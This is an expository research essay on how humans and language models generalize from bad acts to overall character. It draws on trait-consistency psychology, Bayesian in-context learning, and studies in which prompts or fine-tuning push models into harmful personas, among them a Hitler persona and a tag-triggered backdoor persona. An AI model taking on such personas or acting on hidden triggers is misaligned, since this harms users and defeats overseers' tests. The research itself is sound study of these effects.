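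### Graded traits and discrete types

The formula represents character as a matter of degree. Each bad act moves the estimate a little, and later acts move it less. If a learner instead sorts characters into a few types, its estimate can change abruptly.

Suppose one character in a thousand is a villain and the rest are ordinary. In every domain, the badness of acts averages 0 for ordinary characters and 8 for villains, with a variance of 4 for both. The learner sees acts that each score 6. Such an act is about 55 times as probable from a villain as from an ordinary character. The table compares this learner with one that uses the graded formula and the variances from the earlier example.

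| Acts seen in one domain, each scoring 6 | Probability of a villain | Expected shift elsewhere, two types | Expected shift elsewhere, graded trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 75% | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 99.4% | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Limit | 100% | 8.0 | 1.5 |

After one act, the learner whose model includes character types predicts a smaller shift than the other learner, but after two acts it predicts a shift six times as large. It also ends up predicting worse conduct than any it has observed, because it has classified the character as a villain and villains average 8.

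The types a learner recognizes matter as much as the fact that it uses types. If we add a third type that scores 8 in code and 0 everywhere else, and is ten times as common as villains, the probability of a villain levels off at about 9%, as in the three-hypothesis example, and the expected shift outside code levels off at 0.7. Without a type for people who are bad in only one area, the learner has to treat a narrow fault as villainy.

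A learner may also be unsure whether conduct in two domains has a common cause. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) illustrates this with ventriloquism. When a voice comes from close to a puppet, people hear it as coming from the puppet. As the distance grows, the puppet shifts the perceived location more at first, then less, because separate sources become the better explanation. Character could work similarly. If someone's medical advice and code are both slightly careless, general carelessness explains both. But if the code is disastrous and the medical advice only slightly careless, the cause is probably specific to coding, so the code should affect expectations about medicine less. The graded formula cannot produce this reversal, because doubling the observed departure always doubles the expected shift.

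A hierarchical model can include both degrees and types, giving more weight to whichever predicts the data better, so learners do not have to choose between them in advance. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) draws on this idea to compare continuous and discrete priors as accounts of how language models learn from a prompt.

### How a learner can estimate the shared fraction

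A learner can find out how consistent characters are only by observing the same characters in more than one domain. Kemp and colleagues showed the equivalent with 64 marbles drawn from uniform bags. Given 32 marbles from each of two bags, their model became confident about those two bags but not about bags in general. Given two marbles from each of 32 bags, it became confident that bags in general are uniform. Given one marble from each of 64 bags, it learned nothing about uniformity, because one marble can't show whether the others in its bag match it. For a fixed number of observations, the model best learned the overhypothesis that bags are uniform when it was given two marbles from each of as many bags as possible.

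The shared fraction, ρ, is the ratio of two correlations. In the worked example, two acts by the same character in different domains have a correlation of τ² / (τ² + σ² + s²), or 0.125. Two acts in the same domain have a correlation of (τ² + σ²) / (τ² + σ² + s²), or 0.5. Dividing the first by the second gives ρ = 0.25. Both correlations are necessary because a low correlation between domains could mean either that characters are inconsistent across domains or that single acts predict little even within a domain.

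A learner can know a lot about consistency in general while knowing little about any particular character. Ambuehl and colleagues call this advantage the "blessing of abstraction". Evidence from many cases accumulates at the higher level, even when each case supplies only a little. Pre-training text contains a huge number of characters, most of them only briefly, so it could in principle support a precise estimate of ρ. But much of that text shows its writer in only one domain. An anonymous answer on a programming forum doesn't show how its writer treats patients or money. Novels and biographies follow the same person through many situations, so they may influence the estimate far more than their share of the text suggests.

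Training on text may not produce overhypotheses of this kind. Cacioli (2026), in *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction*, trained small language models on sentences about invented objects. Objects with the same name always had the same shape but varied in color and texture. Across 120 training runs, the models always picked the right shape for names they had seen but did no better than chance for new names. The hierarchical model of Kemp and colleagues learned from the same data that objects with the same name share a shape.

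This is weak evidence about large models. Cacioli's largest had 25.6 million weights, thousands of times fewer than a modern chat model. The main test, as he describes it, also presented a new name and asked the model to choose between two shapes. Knowing that objects with the same name share a shape does not help with that choice until you have seen an object with that name. In a more informative second test, when texture was the stable feature, the models chose correctly at least 98% of the time with the usual sentence pattern, but no more than 24% of the time from the name alone. They had apparently learned which words fit which sentences, but not how the categories were organized.

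### Learning from the wrong population

A learner can estimate the shared fraction perfectly and still generalize badly if it learned from characters unlike the one it must judge. Suppose fictional characters have τ² = 3 and σ² = 1, so ρ = 0.75, while the relevant population has the worked example's values, with ρ = 0.25. After one bad act, a learner that relies on fiction uses a weight of 0.375 when the correct weight is 0.125. After four acts in one domain, it uses 0.6 instead of 0.2, and in the limit it uses 0.75 instead of 0.25. The shift it expects is three times too large at each of these stages, and more examples from the same domain never correct the error. Examples from other domains reduce the error, so with unlimited acts in each of four domains, the learner's weight is 0.92 and the correct weight is 0.57.

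A learner can also generalize too narrowly. If it is used to very inconsistent characters, it would treat a doctor's fraudulent billing as irrelevant to the rest of the doctor's work, and might miss a real danger to patients.

People carry overhypotheses into new tasks, which can hurt their performance when the tasks differ. Jiang and Lucas (2022), in *Actively learning to learn causal relationships*, asked 212 people to work out which blocks would activate a machine. Some machines needed only one of the right blocks and others needed at least two. Someone who has learned that one is enough will sensibly test blocks one at a time, but on the other kind of machine every such test fails and reveals nothing about which blocks are right. Jiang and Lucas predicted that people trained on the wrong kind of machine would test less efficiently and answer less accurately, and the trends in participants'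 behavior supported their model.

Some evidence suggests that language models may get their beliefs about character partly from fiction. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend et al., 2026) used millions of volunteer ratings of fictional characters to calculate which of 385 traits people see as going together. It then compared this pattern with the relations between the same traits in the internal activity of Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and found a correlation of 0.77. Part of the agreement came from the method, because the prompts named fictional characters as examples of each trait. Removing the names lowered the correlation from 0.78 to 0.64 on the 220 traits that allowed a direct comparison.

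This result shows which traits the model links, but ρ depends on how strongly it links them. The correlation of 0.77 would be the same if every link in the model were twice as strong as in the human ratings. The ratings also record people's impressions, and people may see characters as more consistent than they are.

*Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (2024) compared how strongly the "dark triad" traits of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy are correlated in people and in language models. The correlations range from 0.25 to 0.50 in people and from 0.90 to 0.97 in the models. These figures are not estimates of ρ, because they relate traits rather than domains. But if a model linked bad conduct in code and in medicine as strongly as it linked these traits, it would carry over nearly everything it learned from one to the other.

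Newer models seem to do better, at least on less sinister traits. *Imperfectly Imperfect* (2026) tested whether simulated people show the same correlations as real people across 16 pairs of measures. Gemini 3.5 Flash preserved 13 of them, Claude Sonnet 5 preserved 11 and DeepSeek V4-Pro preserved 10. The largest error was an exaggerated correlation between two tests of whether someone stops to question an intuitive but wrong answer. The correlation is 0.36 in people but was 0.88 to 0.97 in the simulations.

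Feng, Fang and Evans (2026), in *The Illusion of Debiasing*, came closer to measuring how far a change in one trait spreads. They prompted three models to play someone high or low in a single trait, such as honesty or conscientiousness, and measured how much the other traits moved for each point of change in that trait. They compared the results with the same relationships in almost 26,000 people. GPT-4o-mini's average error relative to the human data was 0.34 when the prompt lowered a trait and 0.69 when it raised one. For DeepSeek-V3.2, it was 0.30 and 0.37. The spread therefore depends on the model and on the direction of the change, so a single value of ρ may not describe either model well.

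A more flexible learner could keep a separate value of ρ for each kind of character, such as fictional villains, working programmers and AI assistants. Kemp and colleagues built a second version of their model that similarly sorts categories into kinds, each with its own α and β. From two examples in each of four categories, it learned that solid objects with the same name share a shape, while substances with the same name share a material.

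The learner would then have to decide which kind a new character belongs to, and a preference for simplicity can make it choose wrongly. The prior that Kemp and colleagues used favors a small number of kinds. Once their model has sorted 100 categories, the prior probability that the next one starts a new kind is only about 0.5%. A learner with the same preference that had read about many humans and fictional robots before meeting its first real AI assistant would tend to group the assistant with them and expect it to be as consistent as they are. It would give assistants a kind of their own once it had seen enough of how they behave across domains.

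## How closely do bad traits go together in people?

Nearly all the characters in a language model's training text are people or were invented by people. If someone who cheats in one situation usually cheats, lies and steals in others, then a model that generalizes from one fault to many has learned an accurate pattern. Psychologists have spent about a century measuring how consistent people are. They have also studied how consistent people think others are. Those beliefs could influence a model just as much, since much of what people write about each other is opinion.

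### Honesty in schoolchildren

In the 1920s, the psychologists Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave nearly 11,000 American schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal with apparently no risk of being caught. In one test, described in *Studies in Deceit* (1928), children sat an exam and the researchers secretly copied their papers overnight. The next day the children marked their own work with an answer key, so the researchers could detect any answers they had changed. In another test, children had to mark points inside small circles with their eyes closed, which is so hard that a high score meant a child had peeked. In other tests, they had a chance to keep coins from a puzzle box or exaggerate their athletic results.

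The average correlation between two different tests of honesty was about 0.23. A child who was one standard deviation more dishonest than average on one test was, on average, only about a quarter of a standard deviation more dishonest on another. But children were much more consistent when they faced the same temptation twice. Copying from an answer key in March correlated at 0.79 with copying from a key on a similar test in October. Hartshorne and May concluded that children had habits tied to particular situations rather than a general trait of honesty.

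The ratio of these two correlations, 0.23 / 0.79, gives an estimate of 0.29 for the shared fraction, ρ. The estimate is rough because 0.23 is an average over many tests, while 0.79 comes from one kind of test. If the typical test correlated at only 0.5 with its own repeat, ρ would be 0.46.

### The person-situation debate

In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), the psychologist Walter Mischel argued that the low correlation for honesty was normal. Across many traits, scores on personality questionnaires typically had a correlation of only 0.20 to 0.30 with people's behavior. His critique started a long dispute over whether broad traits exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) calls this dispute the person-situation debate. By the 1980s, many psychologists had abandoned the claim that situations explain nearly all behavior.

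Seymour Epstein (1979) gave one of the main replies. He argued that single acts are poor measures of anyone, just as a single exam question is a poor measure of a student. When he averaged people's behavior over more and more days, the correlation between one set of days and another rose to high levels. A standard formula gives the size of the effect. If single tests have an average correlation of r, then the totals of two separate sets of n tests have a correlation of

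nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

When single tests of honesty correlate at r = 0.23, average scores on two sets of nine tests should correlate at 0.73. So how honest a child is across many situations predicts fairly well how honest they are across many others.

Epstein's reply defends broad traits but doesn't justify broad conclusions from narrow evidence, because repeated acts in one situation still reflect whatever is peculiar to that situation. Mischel and Philip Peake (1982) showed this by measuring 19 kinds of conscientious behavior, such as attending lectures and keeping neat notes, in 63 college students. Averaging repeated observations raised the correlation between measurements of the same behavior from 0.29 to 0.65, but raised the correlation between different behaviors only from 0.08 to 0.13.

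| Study | Correlation between situations or behaviors | Correlation within one | Estimated ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hartshorne and May, honesty | 0.23 | 0.79 | 0.29 |
| Mischel and Peake, single observations | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Mischel and Peake, averaged observations | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.20 |

Douglas Jackson and Sampo Paunonen (1985) objected that some of the 19 behaviors had little to do with conscientiousness. If so, the students were more consistent than these figures suggest.

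Philosophers revived the debate around 2000. John Doris accepted that people have "local" traits, such as temperance when eating at home, but denied that most people have "global" ones that hold across very different situations. He and Gilbert Harman relied on experiments in which small changes had large effects. In one, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, participants heard a crash and a woman's scream from the next room. Of those who were alone, 70% tried to help, compared with 7% of those with a stranger who ignored the noise.

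Such experiments are weaker evidence about ρ than they seem. Correlations between situations could still be high if a passive stranger made everyone less helpful but the kindest people remained the most likely to help. The experiments do show that some bad acts are weak evidence about a person's character. In one of Stanley Milgram's studies, 65% of participants obeyed orders to give what they believed was a lethal electric shock. Even if a cruel person would always obey, obedience would favor cruelty over ordinary character by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.5.

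### A common factor behind dark traits

In *The Dark Core of Personality* (2018), Morten Moshagen, Benjamin Hilbig and Ingo Zettler gave more than 2,500 people questionnaires on nine traits, including egoism, spitefulness, sadism and psychopathy. They found that all nine shared a common factor, which they named D. They define D as a tendency to pursue one's own benefit while accepting or even seeking harm to others, together with beliefs that justify doing so.

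Other psychologists think D is mostly a new name for low Honesty-Humility, one of six dimensions in an established model of personality. For generalization, the name matters less than how strongly the traits correlate, and traits can share a common factor without correlating strongly. If every pair among nine traits had a correlation of 0.4, one component would account for about 47% of the variation, yet someone two standard deviations above average in spite would be expected to be only 0.8 above average in egoism. The correlations among the "dark triad" traits in people are in this range, far below those in some language models.

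Questionnaires may also make the links look stronger than they are. The same person answers every question in one sitting, and someone willing to admit to one ugly attitude may be willing to admit to others. Most of the questions are about general attitudes, so the answers reveal little about whether a person who is spiteful at work is also spiteful at home.

### Why one immoral act counts for so much

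People often give an immoral act more weight than a moral one. Glenn Reeder and Marilynn Brewer (1979) explained this by what people think different kinds of people are likely to do. An honest person almost never steals, but a thief often passes up chances to steal. A theft is therefore strong evidence of dishonesty, while leaving a wallet alone is weak evidence of honesty. For ability, a good performance is stronger evidence than a bad one, because a strong chess player sometimes blunders but a beginner hardly ever plays a brilliant game. John Skowronski and Donal Carlston (1987, 1989) found that people gave more weight to bad acts when judging morality and to good performances when judging ability.

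Bayes' rule justifies this asymmetry if immoral acts are rare among good people. Suppose an honest person steals at 1% of opportunities and a thief at 20%. Seeing one theft multiplies the odds that someone is a thief by 20. Seeing one honest act divides those odds by only about 1.24 (0.99 / 0.80), so it takes about 14 honest acts to cancel a single theft.

The same judgment would be a mistake for common misdeeds. Many of the children in Hartshorne and May's study cheated when it was easy, so one altered answer was poor evidence of a dishonest child. People seem to make some allowance for this. *You are fair, but I expect you to also behave unfairly*, which studied moderate traits and acts, found that people expect a fair person to behave unfairly at times.

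Even an act that is strong evidence of a specific fault may not reveal a broader one. A theft can be overwhelming evidence that someone steals from shops without showing how they treat their friends.

### The halo effect

People also overestimate the links between traits, and sometimes see links that don't exist. In 1920, the psychologist Edward Thorndike examined army officers' ratings of their subordinates and found correlations between traits that he considered too high and too uniform. For example, ratings of physique had a correlation of 0.31 with ratings of intelligence and 0.28 with ratings of character. He concluded that the officers' general impression of each man had influenced every rating, and called this a halo. Modern personality ratings have the same problem. Replication Index's *When personality psychologists are high* (2019) explains that part of the correlation between rated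 traits comes from how favorably the rater sees the person overall.

The halo effect can also apply to bad impressions. In an experiment in *Moral contamination*, participants read about someone who broke a child's arm, either by shoving the child on purpose or by running into the child accidentally, and then rated how bad the person was. Intention made a large difference to the ratings when the person had previously been good or neutral. When the person had been extremely immoral, the average rating was 6.8 for the deliberate shove and 6.1 for the accident, a difference that was not statistically significant.

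This may not be an error. Participants rated the person, and a wicked person who has an accident is still wicked. They might also have reasonably doubted that it was an accident, given the person's history. Thorndike's ratings are better evidence of a mistake, because there is little reason for physique and character to be related.

People's judgments of character have some value despite the halo. Westra argues in *In Defense of Ordinary Moral Character Judgment* that these judgments converge on real psychological properties of the people judged, which is compatible with a low ρ. Friends and colleagues who have seen someone in many situations have the kind of evidence that Epstein showed to be reliable. The halo distorts judgments most when people know only one side of someone and fill in the rest.

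### How firmly people hold a bad impression

*Beliefs about bad people are volatile* (Siegel, Mathys and colleagues, 2018) found that people readily change their minds about someone who behaves badly, at least when the wrongs are mild. This suggests that they don't treat one bad act as proof of a thoroughly bad character. Participants predicted the choices of two people who could earn money by giving a stranger painful electric shocks. The "bad" one would give a shock for £0.43, while the "good" one required £2.40. After each prediction, participants learned what the person had chosen.

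The researchers designed the task so that both people's choices were equally informative, and an ideal Bayesian learner would have learned about them in the same way. But participants were less certain about the bad person and revised their beliefs about that person faster. In a later experiment with 364 participants, the behavior of a person they were judging changed partway through. Participants changed their ratings by an average of 19 points if that person had started out bad and 15 if they had started out good.

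The uncertainty also spread to an unrelated trait. When participants judged both morality and basketball skill, they were less certain about the bad person's basketball skill, although the two people were about equally skilled. If a learner responded to insecure code in this way, it would become less certain about the quality of medical advice without expecting it to be terrible, and one or two good answers would restore its earlier expectations.

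The statistics of the task don't justify participants' extra uncertainty about the bad person, but that uncertainty may still be appropriate outside the task. *A Social Inference Model of Idealization and Devaluation* notes that the results fit a Bayesian learner who thinks bad people's behavior is more changeable. If it is, their recent acts should count for more. Todorov (2018), in *Flexible updating of beliefs in order to forgive*, also sees a benefit in this uncertainty, because people often condemn someone after a single immoral act and it leaves them room to correct the impression.

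Siegel and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to crimes such as assault or murder. Some people hold a much more rigid view of extreme wrongdoing. *The Relationship Between Judgments of Evil and Punishment Judgments* describes a questionnaire on belief in "pure evil", which includes statements that evil people have an essence that is almost impossible to remove. Someone who agrees with these statements sorts people into types and will expect the worst of anyone they consider evil.

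### Characters in stories

Fictional characters may be more consistent than real people. The novelist E. M. Forster (1927) distinguished "round" characters, who can surprise the reader, from "flat" ones, built around a single idea. Flat villains would have a very high ρ.

Some evidence suggests that novelists bundle bad qualities together. John Johnson, Joseph Carroll and colleagues (2008) collected readers' ratings of 435 characters from 201 British novels, mostly from the nineteenth century. Antagonists tended to seek status and dominance, while protagonists were more cooperative. But readers' ratings are subject to the halo effect, so some of this pattern may come from the readers. The study also didn't compare the characters with real people, so it is plausible but unproven that fictional characters are more consistent. To compare ρ in fiction and in life, researchers would need to score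 what both characters and real people do in several domains.

### What value of the shared fraction does this support?

The studies of behavior suggest a ρ of about 0.2 to 0.3 for everyday conduct, and perhaps nearly 0.5 if the typical honesty test was less repeatable than the answer-key test. The 0.25 in the earlier worked example was therefore realistic. For code and medicine, ρ could be lower, because they have less in common than two ways of cheating at school. It could be higher for deliberate harm, if that depends mainly on something like D.

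An average correlation also doesn't show whether it comes from everyone or from a few people. Suppose everyone's conduct varies independently across domains, with a standard deviation of 1, but one person in a hundred is also 5.8 points worse in every domain. The correlation between any two domains is then 0.25, entirely because of that small group. If someone is 2 points worse than average in one domain, they are almost certainly not in the group, and a learner should expect nothing unusual elsewhere. At 6 points worse, they almost certainly are in it, so the learner should expect their conduct to be 5.8 points worse in the other domains too. The graded formula, with the same ρ, would give shifts of 0.5 and 1.5 points.

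Hartshorne and May's results favor the view that ordinary dishonesty varies by degree, since the children's scores formed a continuous range rather than separate honest and dishonest groups. But their tests covered minor acts such as altering answers and stealing coins. A few thoroughly malicious people might barely affect such results, and they are the people most likely to do something like secretly planting security holes in thousands of programs. For acts that extreme, a learner could reasonably generalize further than a ρ of 0.25 suggests, if it had first ruled out incompetence and a fault confined to code.

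## Do models treat examples in a prompt as evidence about a hidden persona?

The studies of people suggest how far a learner should generalize from a bad act. Language models may not generalize the same way. Prompts are the easiest place to test this, because a researcher can add examples one at a time, without changing the weights, and see how the model's replies change. If the model treats the examples as evidence about which persona is speaking, its replies should change slowly while the old persona is still more probable, then quickly as the new one becomes more probable than the old.

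### Inferring what kind of document this is

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) asked why language models can pick up a task from a few examples in a prompt, although nobody trained them to do so and ordinary documents seldom look like lists of examples. They argue that this ability comes from the consistency of ordinary documents. A biography tends to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation, so a model that infers it is reading a biography can predict the next word better. They call the hidden source of this consistency a concept. A persona can also be a hidden source of consistency.

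Their theory assumes that every training document arises in two steps. First, chance picks a concept θ according to a prior p(θ). The concept then sets the probabilities of a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between unseen states and produces a word from each. A model that has learned the training distribution perfectly will respond to a prompt by averaging over concepts:

p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

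The learner in the three-hypothesis example took the same kind of average, but over three characters instead of a whole range of concepts.

To see how examples pick out the right concept, compare a rival θ with the true concept θ*. Let r be the average log-likelihood ratio per example between the two. After n examples, the evidence has multiplied the rival's weight, relative to the true concept's, by

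exp(n × r)

If r is −0.5, ten examples reduce the rival's relative weight to about 1/150 of what it was. As long as r is negative for every rival, the true concept eventually has nearly all the weight.

A prompt can also mislead the model, because it doesn't read like ordinary text. A real biography would be unlikely to follow "Albert Einstein was German" with "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian". Such jumps between examples are improbable under any concept, and they can favor the wrong one. Xie and colleagues therefore require each example to provide enough evidence against every wrong concept to outweigh the effect of the jumps. They also assume that the training data included the true concept. Under these and some more technical conditions, they prove that the model's top prediction becomes the best possible one as the number of examples grows.

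Insecure code does not meet the first requirement if the competing explanations are a broad fault and a fault confined to code, since both predict the same programs. Xie and colleagues show that when test questions are of the same kind as the examples, confusing two concepts often does little harm, because concepts that are hard to tell apart make similar predictions. Their guarantee does not cover a medical question asked after a series of programs, where the two faults predict very different answers.

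They tested the theory on small models trained on 1,000 artificial documents generated from five concepts. Their accuracy improved with more examples and with longer ones. The models learned nothing from prompts if all their training documents came from one concept, or if the prompt used a concept that was missing from training. Rearranging the same four examples could also change accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points.

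### The belief dynamics model

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, applied this idea to personas in real chat models. They consider only two hypotheses, a target persona and everything else, and work with the logarithm of the odds, which turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

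Examples in the prompt add to the likelihood ratio. The team also used activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity directly. They measured the average difference between the model's activity on text that fits the persona and on text that does not, then added some multiple of that difference while the model was running. Since this gives the same push whatever the prompt contains, they treat it as a change in the prior. Their full model is

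log odds = b + a·m + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the log prior odds, m is the strength of the steering, and a is how much effect the steering has. N is the number of examples, γ is the strength of the evidence, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the evidence added by each further example shrinks. Converting log odds into a probability gives an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid.

For illustration, let b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. The last column adds steering worth 2 units of log odds.

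| Examples | Log odds | Probability of the persona | Probability with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 2% | 12% |
| 4 | −2 | 12% | 50% |
| 16 | 0 | 50% | 88% |
| 36 | 2 | 88% | 98% |
| 64 | 4 | 98% | 99.8% |

The persona becomes more probable than not when the log odds pass 0, which happens at

N* = [−(b + a·m) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

Without steering, N* is 16. The steering in the table halves the distance from the prior to 0, which reduces N* to 4. A modest difference in priors can therefore greatly change how many examples it takes to shift a model's persona.

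Bigelow and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with five personas: a psychopath, a Machiavellian, a narcissist, a moral nihilist and someone who believes that life has no meaning. The prompts contained up to 128 examples, each a yes-or-no question about whether the model would make a certain statement, followed by the persona's answer. The persona agreed with half of the statements, so the model could not match it just by agreeing with everything.

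The team fitted the equation at some steering strengths and used it to predict the model's answers at others. The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities was 0.98, and the correlation for the crossover point N* was 0.97. The equation worked about as well on the larger Llama 3.1 70B, which needed only a few examples to start matching the persona. The correlation was lower, at 0.87, for personas that the model gave a higher probability to begin with, such as someone interested in science. With very strong steering, the pattern no longer held, and the model's answers approached 50/50 regardless of the number of examples.

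### Why later examples count for less

If every answer were independent evidence, the log odds would rise in proportion to N. Real models learn more slowly than that. Earlier researchers had found that a model's error in predicting the Nth example shrinks roughly as A/N^α, where A is a constant. Adding this up over all the examples gives

A/1^α + A/2^α + … + A/N^α ≈ A/(1 − α) × N^(1−α)

which is where the last term of the equation comes from. With α = 0.5, a hundred examples carry only ten times as much evidence as one.

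A discount like this makes sense when examples overlap. A questionnaire on narcissism asks about the same few attitudes repeatedly, so the fiftieth answer adds little to the first 49. The sentences of an ordinary document also overlap, because they share an author, a topic and an occasion. Xie and colleagues note that the examples in a prompt are not independent under the training distribution either. It is therefore reasonable for a model trained on such text to give each new sentence less weight than an independent observation.

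The exact form of the discount is harder to justify. Suppose the examples share something unrelated to the persona, such as a topic, and this gives every pair a correlation of r. In a standard statistical model, N of them then count as N / (1 + (N − 1)r) independent examples. With r = 0.1, ten examples count as 5.3 and a hundred count as 9.2, and the total never exceeds 10 however many are added. By contrast, N^(1−α) grows without limit, so a learner that used it would eventually draw too strong a conclusion from a long run of near-duplicates, such as thousands of similar insecure programs.

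Bigelow and colleagues based their discount on the observed pattern of errors, so its good fit does not show that models discount examples because the examples overlap. The models might just learn inefficiently. A direct test would compare repetitive examples with varied ones, since a model that accounts for overlap should discount varied examples less.

### What a good sigmoid fit proves

With four fitted numbers per persona, the belief dynamics model describes results for hundreds of combinations of prompt length and steering strength, and some of these it predicts without having been fitted to them. This is good evidence that examples and steering have separate effects that add up on the log-odds scale.

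The sigmoid curve is weaker evidence that the model infers a persona, because it follows almost automatically from how language models choose words. A model scores every possible next word and converts the scores into probabilities. When the choice is between "yes" and "no", the probability of "yes" is a sigmoid function of the difference between their scores. Any process that steadily raises one score as examples accumulate will therefore produce an S-shaped curve. A model could produce one just by copying the pattern of earlier answers, without representing anyone's character.

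High correlations are also easier to get than they seem. On a steep curve, most probabilities are close to 0 or 1, so an equation that puts the rise in about the right place will correlate strongly with the data. Bigelow and colleagues fitted averages over many randomly chosen sets of examples. An average can be smooth even if each prompt causes a sudden switch at a different point.

The fit also doesn't show that the model's conclusion is justified. The values of b and γ were fitted to the model's own answers, whereas a rational learner would base them on how common narcissists are and how differently they answer. A model that greatly overestimated the probability that it was playing a narcissist could fit the equation just as well. The test questions came from the same questionnaires as the examples, so a narrow habit of answering those questionnaires in a certain way would have looked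 the same as a broad change of persona.

### Harmless facts and a harmful persona

To distinguish a broad persona from a narrow habit, test questions must cover a different subject from the examples. In a February 2026 blog post, *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalization*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues reported such a test. They gave Llama 3.3 70B a series of questions and answers containing harmless facts about Adolf Hitler's life. No single fact identified him, and none concerned politics or ethics. They then asked the model who it was and, in separate conversations, asked it unrelated questions from earlier work on emergent misalignment.

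The share of answers in which the model identified as Hitler rose along a sigmoid, reaching half at about six facts and nearly 100% by 15. The average alignment score on five unrelated questions fell from about 92 to 53 out of 100. On a wider set of 38 questions, including some on everyday life and science, it fell less, from 91 to 74, partly because many of those questions gave the persona little chance to show. The five-question figure is uncertain because the team also describes Llama's alignment as only 20–30% with 32 facts.

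These results are better evidence for persona inference than the questionnaires, because the prompt contained no bad behavior to copy and someone's biography is connected to their opinions only through the person. But identifying a famous individual is much easier than judging character from a bad act. If each fact were true of one person in twenty, six independent facts would favor Hitler over a randomly chosen person by 64 million to 1. His opinions are well documented, so a model that has identified him can predict them. Many different people could have written an insecure program, so a model can only estimate how its author would treat patients. The experiment therefore shows that a prompt can change a model's persona, but not how far a model would generalize from a few faults.

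*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) used the same method on the same model with 15 other personas from history, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and invented types such as a Victorian spiritualist. On average, the model took on the persona's identity in 10% of answers after six facts and 50% after 32. The rate reached 80–100% for the more famous figures but stayed at 0% for some obscure ones, so Hitler was an unusually easy case. Fame should matter on the Bayesian account, because a model can recognize someone from a few facts only if its training data included information about that person.

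Models also differ in how easily they change persona. GPT-4.1 identified as Hitler in up to about 90% of answers, but its alignment score fell only to 70–80. It was much more susceptible than Llama to a prompt based on the Terminator films, whose robot is a killer in the first film and a protector in the second. A single example made about 44% of GPT-4.1's answers match the killer, while Llama reached only about 30% after 32 examples. Different priors for different personas could explain this reversal, but a single general level of suggestibility for each model could not.

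Three other datasets, on German cities, Israeli dishes and old names for birds, produced essentially no change of persona, even with 90 examples in the prompt. Berczi and colleagues suggest that these facts do not point to a persona that is well represented in the training data. But the model fine-tuned on the bird names answered as if it were living in the nineteenth century, so at least that model must have had a suitable persona available. Each name may instead be such weak evidence that, after discounting, even 90 are not enough. Or fine-tuning may change behavior in a way that prompts do not.

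### Counter-evidence in the prompt

If a model treats examples in a prompt as evidence about its persona, examples that contradict a persona should make it less probable. Berczi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 of the facts about Hitler, then filled the prompt with answers typical of an ordinary AI assistant. After two passes through the training data, the model identified as Hitler 71% of the time, and adding the ordinary answers restored 68% of the alignment it had lost. After five passes, it identified as Hitler 99% of the time, and adding them restored only 14%.

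Berczi and colleagues conclude that heavier training had fixed the persona so firmly that the prompt could no longer shift it, but their results could also occur if the model were just as responsive as before. If the counter-evidence always lowered the log odds of the persona by 2, it would reduce a probability of 71% to 25%, but a probability of 99% only to 93%. Those are relative drops of about two-thirds and 6%. The comparison is rough because the team measured recovery in alignment, not identity, but the calculation gives a contrast similar to theirs without any loss of responsiveness.

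Other results fit this account less well. In lightly trained models, the first four to eight counterexamples made the Hitler persona more common, and only further ones made it less common. The team attributes the initial increase to the question-and-answer format resembling the fine-tuning data. Format can be legitimate evidence about who is speaking, but a simple learned association with the format would have the same effect.

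The team also trained a version of GPT-4.1 that adopted the persona only when a formatting tag was present. Counterexamples with the tag reduced the rate at which it identified as Hitler from 60% to 0%, while counterexamples without the tag increased it to 72%. Because a learner with a single belief about the speaker would have moved in the same direction both times, Berczi and colleagues infer that the model keeps separate beliefs for tagged and untagged conversations. If so, good behavior in ordinary conversations provides very little evidence of what a model will do when a trigger is present, and adding more examples of it to the prompt may not help.

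### The martingale objection

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, argue that models fail a basic requirement of Bayesian learning. It applies to data whose order carries no information, such as repeated tosses of one coin. A Bayesian learner cannot expect its beliefs to drift in a particular direction as more data arrives, because if it could, it should already have changed them. Its prediction for the next observation must therefore equal its prediction for any later one:

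P(next observation = z | data so far) = P(kth observation from now = z | data so far)

Under the martingale property, a learner's current prediction should equal the average of its possible predictions after the next observation, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a learner starts out thinking that every possible bias of a coin is equally likely, and then sees one head. It should give the next toss a 2/3 chance of heads. Another head would raise its estimate to 3/4, and a tail would lower it to 1/2. The weighted average is 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, so imagining the next toss doesn't change the learner's estimate.

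Falck and colleagues gave several models a series of observations and had them generate more. After seeing 50 coin tosses, most models passed the tests when they generated 25 more, although GPT-4 often failed. Failures were more common when the models generated 100 tosses. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on made-up patient records. Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 also became certain more slowly than they should have as they saw more data, though GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had seen little data.

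They conclude that learning from a prompt is not Bayesian. This is convincing if it means that those models, now several generations old, did not do exact Bayesian inference. It is weaker evidence against the claim that models roughly infer personas, because small errors accumulate over long sequences. A model with a 1% chance of a slip at each step has a 22% chance of at least one slip in 25 steps and a 63% chance in 100. The order of remarks in a conversation can also carry information, unlike the order of coin tosses, because people change and later remarks respond to earlier ones.

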